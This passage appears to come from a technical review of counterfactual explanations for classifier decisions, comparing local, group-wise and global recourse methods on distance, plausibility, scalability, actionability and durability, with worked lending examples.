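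Amy's case shows how this can happen. She needs one more mark to get in, but suppose that hardly any students at the college have a total below 12. A plausible counterfactual then has to give her three more marks. If the shared direction leads to combinations of marks that real students don't have, no distance along it will make her record plausible. Moving her beyond the one mark she needs for admission would then do little to improve the search's result. Her global explanation looks closer than her local one because it doesn't meet the plausibility requirement.

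The weights in the method make such an outcome likely. Furman and colleagues give the plausibility penalty a weight of 10,000 and distance a weight of 1, so the search will move a record much farther if that makes it plausible. At the local level it can do this for each person separately, but at the global level it has to find one direction for everyone.

On HELOC, the method of Wachter and colleagues, which ignores plausibility, produced local counterfactuals with an average distance of 0.16, and 24% of them were plausible. Requiring plausibility roughly tripled the local distance, to 0.47. The global distance of 0.36 is more than twice the 0.16 that a person would need on average just to change the decision.

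Average distance also varies far more among local methods than between the local, group-wise and global levels. On HELOC, it ranged from 0.16 for the method of Wachter and colleagues to 1.00 for DiCE, which looks for several varied counterfactuals per person. Either a local or a global method can therefore have the shorter average distance, depending on which two are compared. A comparison isolates the effect of sharing an explanation only if both methods reach the same plausibility or neither takes it into account.

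Furman and colleagues also divided each feature's range into ten bins and counted how many bins each feature crossed. This second measure doesn't help here because the entries for their local and global explanations on HELOC are identical (10.75, with a standard deviation of 4.96), even though the distances differ. This looks like another copying error.

### The same comparison without plausibility

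The appendix does contain results for two methods that ignore plausibility, one local and one global. The local method is that of Wachter and colleagues, and the global one is *GLOBE-CE*. These are their average distances on the three datasets with two classes:

| Dataset | Logistic regression, local | Logistic regression, shared direction | Neural network, local | Neural network, shared direction |
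|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Moons | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| HELOC | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The results for Law and Moons are what we would expect from the two colleges. With logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, sharing a direction did not increase the distance. With the neural network, whose boundary can be curved, sharing increased the distance by about 40% on Law and nearly doubled it on Moons, whose two classes form interlocking half-circles.

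HELOC is different because the distance doubled even with logistic regression. With a straight boundary and no limits on the features, some shared direction should add no distance. The most likely explanation is that the search didn't find it. *GLOBE-CE* samples directions at random, and good ones are harder to find with HELOC's 23 features than with the two or three in the other datasets. In practice, the loss from sharing therefore includes any distance added because the search missed a better direction.

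### Failures on handwritten digits

Searches for global explanations failed most clearly on the Digits dataset, where each image has 64 features and an explanation has to turn one numeral into another. With the neural network, *GLOBE-CE* changed no decisions. GLANCE, the method of Kavouras and colleagues, changed 30% of them when Furman and colleagues restricted it to one group. All the local methods they tested changed every decision.

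The other methods' failures do not prove that the images were too varied to share an explanation. Furman and colleagues' global method changed every decision on the same dataset, so suitable directions exist that the other methods missed. But its global explanations had an average distance of 17.1, compared with 11.4 for its local explanations, and only 72% of the global results were plausible.

Splitting people into more groups is useful mainly when a single action fails many of them. With four groups instead of one, GLANCE changed every decision on Digits. Its validity rose from 68% to 84% on Moons with three groups, and from 57% to 84% on Wine with two. There was no such gain on Blobs, Law or HELOC, where one group already had a validity of at least 97%.

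Furman and colleagues also give an example in which their method turns images of nines into zeros and sorts the nines into three groups. One group needs large changes to the image, while another needs much smaller ones. Dropping the plausibility requirement lets more nines share an explanation, and the method then finds only two groups.

### How many groups are enough

Furman and colleagues tested how precision changes with the number of groups on the HELOC dataset with a logistic regression classifier. They fixed the number of groups at each value from 2 to 10 and kept the other settings the same. The table also includes their separate results for global and local explanations with the same data and classifier.

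| Explanation | Distance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.33 | 46% |
| 2 groups | 0.37 | 51% |
| 4 groups | 0.38 | 58% |
| 6 groups | 0.39 | 60% |
| 8 groups | 0.40 | 63% |
| 10 groups | 0.38 | 65% |
| Local | 0.44 | 100% |

As the number of groups increased from 2 to 10, plausibility rose steadily from 51% to 65%, while distance stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 and validity stayed at 98% or 99%. The additional groups let more people reach a realistic record at about the same distance from their real one, which is a gain in specificity that the distances alone don't show.

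Furman and colleagues conclude that the benefits level off after about seven groups. Plausibility was 62% with seven groups and rose by only about one percentage point with each further group. Local explanations reached 100%, while ten groups still left about a third of the applicants with implausible counterfactuals. "Moderate" is a generous description of the group-wise explanations on this dataset, because they were much closer to the global one than to the local ones.

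The results are also hard to reconcile with the version of the method that sets the number of groups automatically. On HELOC, that version produced about 17 groups, and only 7% of its counterfactuals were plausible. Having too few groups can't be the cause, because plausibility was still only 9% when Furman and colleagues turned off the group-count penalty, which left hundreds of groups. The automatic version starts with far more base vectors, which may make its search harder than one that starts with ten. Furman and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Until someone does, an analyst who wants precise group-wise explanations has reason to try several fixed numbers of groups and check how plausible the counterfactuals are for each, instead of relying on the number the method selects.

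## Computing explanations for a whole population

Furman and colleagues rate the scalability of local explanations as low because each one is specific to a person. They rate group-wise explanations as moderate to high and global ones as high. These ratings make sense if the work depends only on the number of explanations, but finding one action that suits thousands of people can take much longer than finding one for a single person.

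### One search per person

If finding one person's counterfactual takes a tenth of a second, a lender that refuses 10,000 people needs about 17 minutes of computing to explain every refusal. A lender that refuses twice as many needs twice as long. Some growth of this kind is hard to avoid, because even a global method has to check whether its action works for each person.

The searches are independent, so ten processors would finish in 100 seconds. Furman and colleagues ran their main experiments on an ordinary Apple M1 processor and adjusted all the records in a test set together instead of one by one.

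A lender can also compute local explanations only when people ask for them. If 200 of the 10,000 people ask, the computing takes 20 seconds. With a global explanation, the lender has to do most of the computing before the first person gets an answer, but each later answer takes almost no time.

An auditor needs to know about the whole population and can't wait for people to request explanations. *GLOBE-CE* raises the concern that combining local explanations may not scale, since each one takes a lot of computation. Sampling solves much of this problem. Local searches for 1,000 randomly chosen refused applicants can estimate the share who have no recourse to within about three percentage points, whether the lender refused 10,000 people or 10 million. However, these searches don't give the auditor a short list of actions that work for most people.

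### Choosing a few actions for everyone

Kavouras and colleagues define the search for such a list as a problem with two aims. Let X be the affected population, C the set of offered actions, X_C the people for whom at least one of these actions works, and rc(C, x) the recourse cost of person x. The problem is to choose C so as to

maximise eff(C) = |X_C| / |X|

and minimise avc(C) = (1 / |X_C|) · Σ rc(C, x), summed over the people in X_C,

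with no more than s actions in C.

The first quantity is effectiveness and the second is average cost. They usually conflict. Suppose Ruth's lender can offer its four refused applicants only one action, and the action can change only one feature:

| Action | Works for | Effectiveness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £6,000 more | Carol | 25% | 1.0 |
| Earn £9,000 more | Carol, David | 50% | 1.5 |
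| Earn £12,000 more | Carol, David, Peter | 75% | 2.0 |
| Earn £15,000 more | All four | 100% | 2.5 |

No action in the table is better than another on both measures, so someone has to decide how much extra cost is acceptable for higher effectiveness. Some actions can be ruled out without that decision. One set of actions dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. "Earn £9,000 more" dominates "repay £5,000" because each works for two people, but earning more has an average cost of 1.5 and repaying has an average cost of 1.67.

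The problem is hard even if cost doesn't matter. Suppose another lender has refused six applicants and can offer two of these three actions:

| Action | Works for |
|---|---|
| Repay £2,000 | Anna, Bilal, Chen |
| Find a guarantor | Dana, Emil, Fay |
| Close two credit cards | Bilal, Chen, Dana, Emil |

The best pair is repayment and a guarantor, which together work for all six. Checking all three possible pairs is easy, but 1,000 candidate actions would give about 41 billion sets of four and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

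Choosing s actions that together get as many refused people as possible approved is a case of the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose s sets that together contain as many items as possible. Maximum coverage is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for every case of it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Kavouras and colleagues prove that choosing actions is at least as hard. They turn each item in any coverage problem into a refused person and each set into an action, then define a classifier that approves a person after an action exactly when the set contains the item. The best s actions correspond to the best s sets, so a fast algorithm for choosing actions would also solve maximum coverage.

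The proof covers the worst case and applies only if s can grow. If s is always four, the time needed to try every set grows only polynomially with the number of candidates, though 41 billion sets are still a lot to test on a large population. The real problem is harder in other ways, because the proof leaves out cost and assumes a complete list of possible actions. No such list exists when an action can involve any amount of money, so every method first has to find good candidates.

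### What greedy selection can and cannot do

A greedy method builds the set one action at a time, always adding the action that works for the most people not yet covered. For the six applicants, it starts with closing credit cards, which works for four. Either of the other actions then adds only one person, so the method ends with five of the six covered.

Greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible effectiveness. This guarantee holds because adding an action never reduces effectiveness and has diminishing returns, meaning that the number of new people an action would help never increases as the set grows. Feige proved in 1998 that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

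Average cost doesn't behave this way. Kavouras and colleagues point out that a new action can lower it by giving people an easier option, or raise it by helping people whose recourse cost is high. If Ruth's lender selected actions greedily for low average cost, it would choose "earn £6,000 more" and stop, because any action that helped someone else would raise the average. That would leave three of the four applicants with no way to get approved.

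Selecting for effectiveness and using cost to break ties gives a better result. The lender starts with "earn £15,000 more", which works for everyone. The best second action is "earn £9,000 more", which brings the average cost down to 2. But "repay £5,000" and "earn £9,000 more" would between them also work for everyone, at an average cost of 1.58. Greedy selection misses this pair because neither action works for more than two people on its own.

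### Finding candidate actions

Rawal and Lakkaraju produce their two-level rules with a method called Actionable Recourse Summaries (AReS). It takes its candidates from combinations of feature values that are common in the data. The Apriori algorithm finds every combination that occurs in at least a chosen share of the records, which was 1% in their experiments. It starts with single values and builds larger combinations only from common smaller ones, since a combination can't be more common than any of its parts.

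AReS then assembles these combinations into triples, each consisting of a subgroup, a current situation and a new situation. For example, one rule might be that people with permanent jobs should reduce their debt to under £1,000 if it is over £5,000. The two situations must involve the same features and differ in at least one value. A thousand common combinations give up to a billion triples to check, which is one reason the method can be slow.

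To choose among the valid triples, AReS adds up four weighted scores:

- how few people would follow a rule and still be refused
- how many people the rules cover
- how easy the features are to change
- how small the changes are

The last two scores count each rule once, however many people it applies to, so a high-cost rule for one person lowers the total as much as a similar rule for a thousand people. Rawal and Lakkaraju limit the result to 20 rules, seven conditions per rule and ten subgroups.

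The method needs a cost for each feature, which even experts find hard to state as a number. Rawal and Lakkaraju instead propose asking experts which of two features is harder to change and converting the answers into costs with the Bradley-Terry model:

p_ij = e^β_i / (e^β_i + e^β_j)

Here p_ij is the share of experts who think feature i is harder to change than feature j, and β_i and β_j are the costs of the two features. If three out of four experts say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, income's cost is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The experiments used random numbers instead of experts' answers.

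Finding the best set of rules is again NP-hard, so AReS uses local search, which repeatedly makes small improvements to a set of rules. This guarantees at least 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the best possible total score, where k is the number of limits and δ is a small positive number. With three limits, that is just under 19%. Rawal and Lakkaraju also derive an upper bound on the share of people who receive a rule that doesn't work, assuming that everyone has some recourse. Under the 19% guarantee, this bound is about 81%, so it offers little practical assurance.

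The experimental results are much better than the guarantee. With a neural network, the rules worked for 99% of the refused people in the COMPAS data, 78% in a German credit dataset and 97% in a dataset of bail decisions. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, they worked for only 40% in the credit data. Adding more than about 10 to 15 rules generally did not raise these percentages.

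Counterfactual Explanation Trees, by Kanamori and colleagues, avoid the long list of triples. The method finds an action for each group in each decision tree it considers by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Solvers can find the best answer exactly, but the time they need can grow very quickly with the size of the problem.

T-CREx, which Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), trains decision trees to imitate the classifier. It uses the trees to find rules that describe where approval is likely, such as "income over £27,000 and no debt". It then adds "metarules", which identify the easiest rule to reach from each region of the data. The same computation serves an applicant, who needs only the metarule that fits their own record, and an auditor, who can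 read all of them.

Furman and colleagues found that T-CREx ran quickly but produced more groups than their own method, averaging 27 compared with 17 on HELOC and 91 compared with about three on the handwritten digits. On the artificial Blobs dataset, they report an average distance of 0.01 for T-CREx and 0.23 for the method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the nearest counterfactual. Since both methods changed every decision, the two distances probably don't measure the same thing.

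*GLOBE-CE* relies on speed rather than careful selection. It generates many random directions of equal cost and tests how many decisions each one changes. It keeps the direction that changes the most and tries it at up to 1,000 magnitudes, recording the smallest that changes each person's decision. When it needs several directions, it greedily adds whichever one helps the most additional people. These steps require only the classifier's predictions, which can be computed in large batches.

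### Building shared actions from local searches

GLANCE, the method of Kavouras and colleagues, starts with local explanations. Its main version groups refused people into k small clusters and uses a local method to find m candidate actions for the centre of each. It then merges clusters, pooling their candidates, until only s remain, and chooses the most effective candidate for each.

This choice gives effectiveness priority over cost. Kavouras and colleagues say that it may mean selecting an action that works for everyone at an average cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98% of people at a cost of 1. People can still choose any of the final actions that works for them, which often lowers their cost.

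The paper gives the running time as

O(k·n·d·I + k·m·T_CF + k²·(k − s)·d + k·n·m·T_model)

where n is the number of people, d the number of features and I the number of rounds needed to form the initial clusters. T_CF is the time for one local search and T_model the time for one prediction. The four terms cover forming the clusters, finding candidates, merging clusters and testing the candidates on people. The number of local searches is therefore k·m, however many people there are.

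Suppose GLANCE uses 100 clusters with ten candidates each, and that a local search takes a tenth of a second and a prediction takes a millionth of a second. Finding the candidates then takes 100 seconds, and testing them all on 10,000 people takes another 10 seconds. Separate local searches for these people would take 1,000 seconds. For a million people, local searches would take about 28 hours, compared with 18 minutes for GLANCE. Local searches would be quicker for fewer than about 1,000 people. A global method can therefore scale better when the lender needs an answer for everyone, although these figures leave out the time needed to form and merge the clusters.

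The local method also affects the quality of the shared actions. In an earlier, October 2024 version of the paper, Kavouras and colleagues tried four ways to generate candidates. Their main results used DiCE, which here changed features at random until the decision changed. A similar method of their own, which changes only the most important features, gave the lowest average cost in 41 of 60 tests, compared with 15 for DiCE. It sometimes achieved the lower cost by helping fewer people. On HELOC with a neural network, it reduced the average cost from 11.2 to 2.5, but effectiveness fell from nearly 100% to 94%.

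The other two generators start from the records of real people who were approved. One copies the most similar record, and the other moves towards that record and stops if it finds an approval on the way. These searches are simple, but they can recommend much larger changes than people need to make. On HELOC with logistic regression, copying the nearest records gave an average cost of 21.5, compared with 1.55 for DiCE.

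The tree-based version of GLANCE starts with everyone in one group and splits it by a feature if separate actions for the resulting groups are effective enough. It then considers splitting those groups in the same way. Unlike Counterfactual Explanation Trees, it doesn't need a mixed-integer program for each group.

### A benchmark with four actions

Kavouras and colleagues compared the main version of GLANCE with five alternatives. They used five datasets and three classifiers (a neural network, logistic regression and boosted trees), and allowed each method at most four actions. Cost was one unit for each category changed or for each tenth of a numerical feature's range. Group-CF is the algorithm from *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, and Fast AReS is a quicker implementation of AReS. The ranges below cover the average results for each combination of dataset and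 classifier:

| Method | Effectiveness | Average cost | Times GLANCE dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLANCE | 95–100% | 1.0–20.0 | – |
| Group-CF | 78–100% | 1.4–10.1 | 9 of 15 |
| GLOBE-CE, several directions | 70–100% | 1.6–128 | 12 of 15 |
| Counterfactual Explanation Trees | 58–100% | 1.0–12.5 | 6 of 12 |
| GLOBE-CE, one direction | 28–100% | 0.7–32.7 | 13 of 15 |
| Fast AReS | 6–75% | 1.0–1.2 | 1 of 15 |

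GLANCE dominated the other method in 41 of 72 comparisons and was dominated in one. In the other 30, each method was better on one measure. The one loss was narrow, with an effectiveness of 99.94% against 99.96% and an average cost of 11.24 against 11.07.

Fast AReS shows that counting dominance can hide a method's low effectiveness. GLANCE dominated Fast AReS only once, although Fast AReS never helped more than about three-quarters of the people. Those it helped were mostly close to approval, so its average cost was low. Kavouras and colleagues therefore ran GLANCE again with its effectiveness reduced to about the level of each competitor. They report that GLANCE then dominated all of them, but the detailed results in the 2024 version include exceptions. On HELOC with boosted trees, for example, GLANCE had an average cost of 8.45 and an effectiveness of 82%, compared with 5.63 and 78% for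 Group-CF.

The averages also hide large differences between runs. Using one direction for a neural network on HELOC, *GLOBE-CE* had a mean effectiveness of 47% and a standard deviation of 45 percentage points over five splits of the data, so the direction it found must have worked for most people in some splits and very few in others. GLANCE's effectiveness was much more stable, with a standard deviation of at most about three points.

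Kavouras and colleagues created GLANCE, designed the benchmark and ran the competing methods, so the results call for some caution. The limit of four actions suits GLANCE, which takes the number of actions as a setting. *GLOBE-CE* normally gives each person their own magnitude, but here it could use only four. With a neural network on the Adult income dataset, removing this restriction cut its average cost from 3.3 to 1.2, compared with 4.6 for GLANCE. But the unrestricted version used an average of 322 different actions, so a reader who needed a short list would still have reason to prefer GLANCE.

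The limit was probably even worse for Fast AReS. On a credit card default dataset, also with a neural network, it helped 19% of people in this benchmark but 99.8% in the *GLOBE-CE* experiments. Allowing eight rules instead of four raised the figure only to 24%. Rawal and Lakkaraju needed 10 to 15 rules for the best results on their own datasets, so a test with four is weak evidence of how well the method normally works.

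Kavouras and colleagues also ran two competing methods with different software. They replaced the commercial solver in Counterfactual Explanation Trees with another they had a licence for, and they wrote their own code for Group-CF because the original instructions were unclear. They don't report how these changes affected the results.

### Running times

The 2024 version gives running times for each dataset. These are the averages in seconds for the neural network with at most four actions:

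| Dataset | Records | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLANCE | Fast AReS | Group-CF | Counterfactual Explanation Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1.0 | 78 | 119 | 26 | 230 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 1.1 | 177 | 59 | 173 | 1,339 |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 1.4 | 307 | 1,562 | 469 | 11,090 |
| Default Credit | 30,000 | 3.3 | 291 | 789 | 2,416 | 4,405 |
| Adult | 30,161 | 6.6 | 247 | 267 | 3,225 | No result after 20 hours |

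Adult has about 30 times as many records as German Credit. GLANCE took about three times as long on Adult and GLOBE-CE between six and seven times as long, so both deserve a rating of "high". Group-CF took about 126 times as long. Counterfactual Explanation Trees took over three hours on HELOC and produced no results on Adult with any of the three classifiers, although a different solver might have done better.

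The number of records doesn't explain all the differences in running time. Fast AReS and Counterfactual Explanation Trees both took longer on HELOC than on Default Credit, which has three times as many records. The search for rules or actions may have been harder on HELOC because all 23 of its features are numerical, whereas Default Credit has several categorical ones.

The tests in *GLOBE-CE* show that a better implementation can make AReS much faster. The original AReS took between 101 and 9,999 seconds. The highest figure recurs several times and appears to be a time limit. On HELOC, the original reached it with all three classifiers and never helped more than about 5% of people. Across the same datasets and classifiers, Fast AReS took between 9 and 127 seconds, and the GLOBE-CE method took between 2 and 12.

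A short running time is useful only if the explanation works. In Furman and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, *GLOBE-CE* took about a second but failed completely, while GLANCE took over 11 minutes and failed for most images. On Blobs, where all three global methods changed nearly every decision, *GLOBE-CE* took 0.7 seconds, Furman and colleagues' method took 7.9 seconds and GLANCE took 43 seconds.

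Furman and colleagues also timed their method on HELOC with an ordinary processor (CPU) and with a graphics processor (GPU), which can do many calculations at once:

| Explanation | Classifier | CPU, seconds | GPU, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Logistic regression | 27 | 19 |
| Global | Neural network | 32 | 32 |
| Group-wise | Logistic regression | 230 | 18 |
| Group-wise | Neural network | 238 | 31 |

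Group-wise explanations took about seven to eight times as long as global ones on the CPU, but almost the same time on the GPU. The "moderate-high" rating for group-wise explanations therefore depends partly on the hardware.

The group-wise method's memory use grows with the square of the number of people, because it starts with one base vector per person and stores a score for every combination of person and base vector. A thousand people require a million scores, and 100,000 people require 10 billion. At four bytes per score, that is 40 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the computer used for the main experiments. The local version's memory use scales better because it needs only one number per person and feature, or 2.3 million numbers for 100,000 people with HELOC's 23 features. Fixing the number of groups at ten would reduce the group-wise method's 10 billion scores to a million.

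## Whether the people affected can act on the explanation

Furman and colleagues rate actionability as high for local explanations, high per group for group-wise ones and low for global ones. Ruth can act on "repay £5,000" only if her debt is something she can change and she can afford the repayment. The repayment also has to change the lender's decision, and the lender has to stand by the new decision when she comes back, perhaps a year later. The validity and effectiveness figures in the experiments so far measure only whether an action changes the current classifier's decision.

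### Features that people cannot change

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, wrote down which changes are possible in the HELOC data on home equity credit. They kept 5,842 applications with complete records and turned most features into yes/no questions, such as whether an applicant uses at least half of their revolving credit. Of the resulting 43 features, applicants can change 31, subject to limits like these:

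| Limit | Example from HELOC |
|---|---|
| Immutable feature | Nobody can undo a past payment that was 90 days late. |
| One-way change | The average age of an applicant's accounts can only rise. |
| Side effect | Someone who last paid late within the past three years can change that only by waiting, which lengthens their account history. |

Some of the rules are debatable. The analysis holds fixed an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, although that estimate would presumably improve as the applicant paid off debt. Another rule links the number of revolving accounts with a balance to the total number of revolving accounts, although people can pay off a credit card and keep it open. The paper also contradicts itself about the share of revolving credit in use, which can only increase according to its table but only decrease according to the accompanying rule. If the software applied both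 restrictions, the results would overstate how many applicants have no recourse.

To find out whether changing a feature would help, Cheon and colleagues consider every record that a person could reach by changing it, including any side effects. The feature's responsiveness score is the share of these records that the classifier approves:

μⱼ(x) = (approved records in Rⱼ(x)) / (all records in Rⱼ(x))

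Here x is the person's record and Rⱼ(x) is the set of records they can reach by changing feature j. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The classifier would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get them approved, so it has a score of 1, while age has a score of 0.

If every feature has a score of 0, the person either has no recourse or has to change several features together. Cheon and colleagues distinguished these cases for three classifiers, which all refused between 56% and 58% of the HELOC applicants:

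| Classifier | No recourse | One feature is enough | Several features must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| Random forest | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| Boosted trees | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |

With boosted trees, more than half of the refused applicants could do nothing to gain approval, so they could not have acted on any explanation, whether local, group-wise or global. On two other credit datasets, the share with no recourse ranged from 0.2% to 28.6%, depending on the classifier.

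A local explanation may not help people find recourse even when they have it. American lenders commonly send refused applicants a list of the features that most influenced the decision, using scoring methods such as SHAP and LIME. With logistic regression on HELOC, 41% of refused applicants could have gained approval by changing one feature. The SHAP lists included such a feature for only 22.7% of refused applicants, and the LIME lists for 7.3%. The SHAP lists therefore omitted any such feature for about 45% of the people whom one change would have helped, and the LIME lists for 82%. These lists do not merit the "high" rating for local explanations, though counterfactuals may.

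*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) reports a related test of classifiers that predict reoffending. The test counted a prediction as fixed if at most 1% of the combinations of feature values a defendant could reach would change it. Of the defendants predicted to reoffend, 17.3% had fixed predictions even if they could "clear" their criminal history. Most of these cases arose from age at release and drug abuse, which the analysis treated as unchangeable.

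Tests on existing records cannot guarantee that future applicants will have recourse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) therefore examines whole regions of possible records. Its method can prove that everyone in a region has recourse, or find smaller regions in which nobody does. A lender cannot get this general information about its classifier from any collection of local explanations.

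### Costs that differ from person to person

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that distances computed from a dataset are a poor guide to how hard a change is for someone. Two lenders with the same approval rule can give different advice because they have different customers. Ruth's lender tells her to repay £5,000 because that change has a distance of 1.67, compared with 2.5 for earning £15,000 more. If the debts of another lender's customers typically differed by £1,500 instead of £3,000, the repayment would have a distance of 3.33, and that lender would tell Ruth to earn more, even though her own circumstances were the same.

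The same change can also be easy for one person and very hard for another, and it may affect parts of a person's life that the lender knows nothing about. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who wants to move to a job with better health insurance. Following advice to stay longer with the current employer would mean giving up that insurance. An applicant who would be approved after six more months in a job has little reason to spend those months on gruelling work to earn a raise. But someone who needs the loan immediately might do better to find a higher-paying job.

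A lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about people's health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues point out that this would invade their privacy in order to respect their autonomy. The lender could also still choose advice that served its own interests, such as telling an applicant how to qualify for the loan with the most profitable interest rate.

One reply is to offer several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues argue that a diverse set will often be more informative than the closest one alone. Ruth's lender could tell her to repay £5,000, to earn £15,000 more, or to repay £3,000 and earn £6,000 more. She could then choose between these options using knowledge the lender doesn't have. Barocas and colleagues accept this advantage, but warn that enough options will reveal the model.

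Responsiveness scores also avoid the problem, because they require only limits on what people can change, not estimates of how hard each change is. However, a score of 1 for "find a guarantor" is little help to someone who doesn't know anyone willing to be one.

### Changes that affect other features

Barocas and colleagues also object to the assumption that one feature can change while the others stay the same. Changing jobs for higher pay can count against an applicant, as it could for Ruth, while waiting for a raise lengthens their time with their employer. The income stated in a counterfactual may therefore be too low for an applicant who changes jobs and higher than necessary for one who waits, and an explanation that mentions only income leaves this out.

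*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) answers this objection with a method that searches for the lowest-cost action instead of the closest altered record. It relies on a causal model, which is a set of equations for how features influence one another. The method finds the action A that solves

minimise over A:  cost(A), subject to h(x*) ≠ h(x), where x* = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here h is the classifier and x is the person's record. F⁻¹ takes the record and computes the background factors that the equations don't explain, and F_A recalculates the record with the action applied. The result, x*, includes the action's side effects.

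Suppose Ruth would use half of any increase in income to pay down her debt. Each extra £1,000 of income would then raise her score by £2,500, because it would also reduce her debt by £500. She would need to earn only £6,000 more, which would leave her with an income of £36,000 and a debt of £3,000. Earning £6,000 more has a cost of 1, compared with 1.67 for repaying £5,000, so the best advice changes from repaying debt to earning more.

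If Peter used extra income in the same way, the best shared advice for all four applicants would also change, from "earn £15,000 more" to "earn £9,000 more". Ignoring side effects can therefore make a global explanation look harder to act on than it is.

This approach depends on an accurate causal model. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that learning one from data may require assuming that there is no hidden confounding, which can be unrealistic. A confounder is an outside factor that affects two features. For example, help from relatives might lead some people to both better jobs and lower debts. People with higher incomes would then tend to have lower debts in the data, even if a raise alone would not reduce Ruth's debt. She might earn £6,000 more, as advised, and the lender would still refuse her.

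### What changes when people share an explanation

If a global explanation has an effectiveness of 80%, one in five affected people cannot get the outcome they want through any of the actions it offers. Some of them may be able to get it through other actions, but they can't learn this from the explanation.

Effectiveness can also look too high if a method allows changes that people can't make. Under Cheon and colleagues' rules for the HELOC data, no set of actions could work for more than 77.8% of refused applicants with logistic regression, or 46.9% with boosted trees. *GLOBE-CE*'s directions worked for 100% and 80% respectively. The two teams prepared the data differently and trained their own classifiers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the shared directions included changes that Cheon and colleagues would rule out.

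Limits on change can also prevent a group from sharing a destination. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) builds a network of real records and links two of them if the change from one to the other is small and feasible. An approved record is a feasible counterfactual for someone only if a chain of links leads to it from their own record. If the network has separate parts, explaining a whole group takes at least one counterfactual for each part that contains members of the group. For instance, HELOC applicants who have paid late can never match the record of someone who hasn't, so the two kinds of applicant need different destinations. They could still share an action, such as paying down their credit cards.

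The "high per group" rating depends on everyone in a group being able to make the same change. Furman and colleagues group people by the changes they need, which doesn't guarantee that everyone in a group can make them. Ruth and Peter both need to repay debt, but perhaps only Peter has the savings to do so.

If an explanation gives people only a shared direction of change, they have to guess how far to go. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit and whom a boosted-trees classifier would have approved at any level below 50.4%, or between 65.1% and 67.7%. If this person had cut their use to 66% and then to 55%, they would have gained approval and then lost it. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would gain approval was a drop of at least 581. Barocas and colleagues consider it unrealistic that a real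 lender's model would ever contain such a rule. This experimental classifier doesn't prove them wrong, but it shows that the direction can be as hard to guess as the distance. Furman and colleagues use personal magnitudes, which supply an endpoint, but only if the lender tells each applicant their own.

The "low" rating for global explanations fits a single action better than a menu. If Ruth couldn't raise the money to repay her debt, a menu that included "repay £5,000" and "earn £15,000 more" would be more useful to her than a local explanation that mentioned only the debt. The lender could also mark which options would work for each applicant, which takes only one prediction per option.

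### When the applicant returns

Lenders regularly retrain their classifiers as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. Anyone who made the recommended changes would then get the loan, even if the lender had since replaced its classifier.

Without such a promise, the closest counterfactual is fragile advice because it takes a person only as far as the decision boundary. Suppose the lender raises its threshold from £27,000 to £30,000 while the four applicants are carrying out their actions. These are their scores when they return:

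| Applicant | Local | Group-wise | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | £27,000 | £27,000 | £27,000 |
| Peter | £27,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Carol | £27,000 | £30,000 | £36,000 |
| David | £27,000 | £27,000 | £33,000 |
| *Approved* | *0 of 4* | *2 of 4* | *3 of 4* |

The shared actions hold up better because they require most people to do more than they originally needed. A deliberate safety margin would achieve this more efficiently. Local actions aimed at a score of £30,000 would work for all four applicants at an average cost of 1.79, whereas the global action has a cost of 2.5 and does not work for Ruth.

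### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can raise the threshold if people are competing for a limited number of places. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four people apply for two places. The lender refuses two of them and tells them to reach the threshold score of 0.51, which both do. By then, two new people have applied, one of them with a higher score, so the lender has to refuse one of the people who followed its advice.

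*Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) simulated this kind of competition. In each round, new applicants arrived and successful ones left, while the others could improve their records and try again. The simulation varied how much effort people made and how closely they followed the advice. The paper measured the reliability of recourse as the probability that someone who took the recommended action would succeed. Recourse was reliable under only a small set of conditions.

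Much of the problem is that places are limited. Suppose a lender can accept 40 of 100 applicants, and the same 100 people then compete again. At most 40 of the 60 it refused can get in, and only by displacing everyone it accepted the first time. If all 60 improve just enough to match the lowest accepted score, they still score no higher than any of the original 40. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tested such advice on four real datasets and two artificial ones. Following it took effort but did not significantly improve people's overall chances compared with doing nothing.

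Jabbari therefore tried higher targets, either one score for everyone or a personal score for each person. In both cases, people made the lowest-cost changes that reached their target. On a dataset of Californian incomes, about 51% of the people initially refused were accepted under each approach, but the average cost was 0.61 with a common target and 1.11 with personal ones. Personal targets achieved the highest acceptance rates overall, at a higher cost.

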